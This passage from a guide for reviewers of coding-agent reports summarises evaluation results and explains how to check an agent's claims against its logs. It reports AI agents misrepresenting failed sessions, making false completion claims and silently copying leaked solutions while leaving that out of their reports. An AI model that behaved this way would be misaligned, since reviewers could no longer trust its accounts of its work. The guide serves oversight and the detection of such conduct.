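| Silent use of a leaked answer | The model finds the solution in its coding environment and uses it without telling the user | Mythos 5.1: 70.1% |
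| Dishonest session summaries (June) | The model misrepresents a coding session with failing tests and missing features | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2%; Fable 5: 4.6%; Opus 4.8: 3.7% |

Only the definition of false completion claims mentions verification, and false claims of verification aren't counted separately. Anthropic had another model score about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic warns that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so a reviewer can't use them to tell how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

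The rate of 0.18 per cent is not directly comparable with the 37.24 per cent of reports that contained an unfaithful claim in Yang and colleagues' study. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear contradictions, and ran it on training tasks. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went further than the evidence, and they studied various agents in real projects. For example, the agent in the OpenCode case did not misstate its test, so a classifier for clear contradictions might well not have flagged its report.

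The June figures suggest that newer models are much more honest about failures that are visible in the session. They don't cover an agent whose tests pass because they repeat its own misreading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test for a related weakness, "Uncritically reporting flawed results". It also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

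The 70.1 per cent figure comes from a small set of tests and concerns an omission from the agent's report. An agent that copies a leaked solution can truthfully report that the fix is in place and the tests pass. A reviewer who checks only those claims will miss the copying, and has to read the log to see where the solution came from.

Developers' tests also leave out many working conditions. Anthropic notes that its simulated investigations have limited coverage of very long runs and of several agents working together, the conditions in which a reviewer is most likely to depend on reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

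### What the record cannot show

A log may not contain every check. An agent can run ten tests inside one script and print only the last result, or hand part of the work to another agent whose log is stored elsewhere. Some harnesses replace old messages with a summary when a run gets long. In one of Li, Zhou and colleagues' runs, openJiuwen reduced 1,450 messages to three. A reviewer with only the shortened version would have the agent's account of its early checks but not the observations themselves.

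The reviewer should ask for the harness's original logs, including those of any helper agents, and read each command as well as its output. If a command filters or shortens the output, the reviewer should ask for the full result. If the agent could have run checks outside the logs, a record that shows only passes may leave out failed attempts.

Even a complete log is not always enough to settle a claim. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of their 395 claims (14 per cent) because the records did not show the state of the work at the time, so they left those claims unresolved. A reviewer can likewise mark such a claim as unsupported until somebody checks the system.

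Checking the log also won't correct a misreading that the agent and the reviewer share. A reviewer who misreads the ticket rule the way the agent did will mark the claims about overdue tickets and the 30-day rule as supported. A shared misreading is more likely if the reviewer reads the agent's report first, because its account of the rule may influence how the reviewer reads the request.

As a precaution, the reviewer can read the request before anything else and write down the expected result for a few borderline cases, such as tickets at 29, 30 and 31 days. The reviewer can then compare these answers with the agent's tests and ask the company about any case the request doesn't settle.
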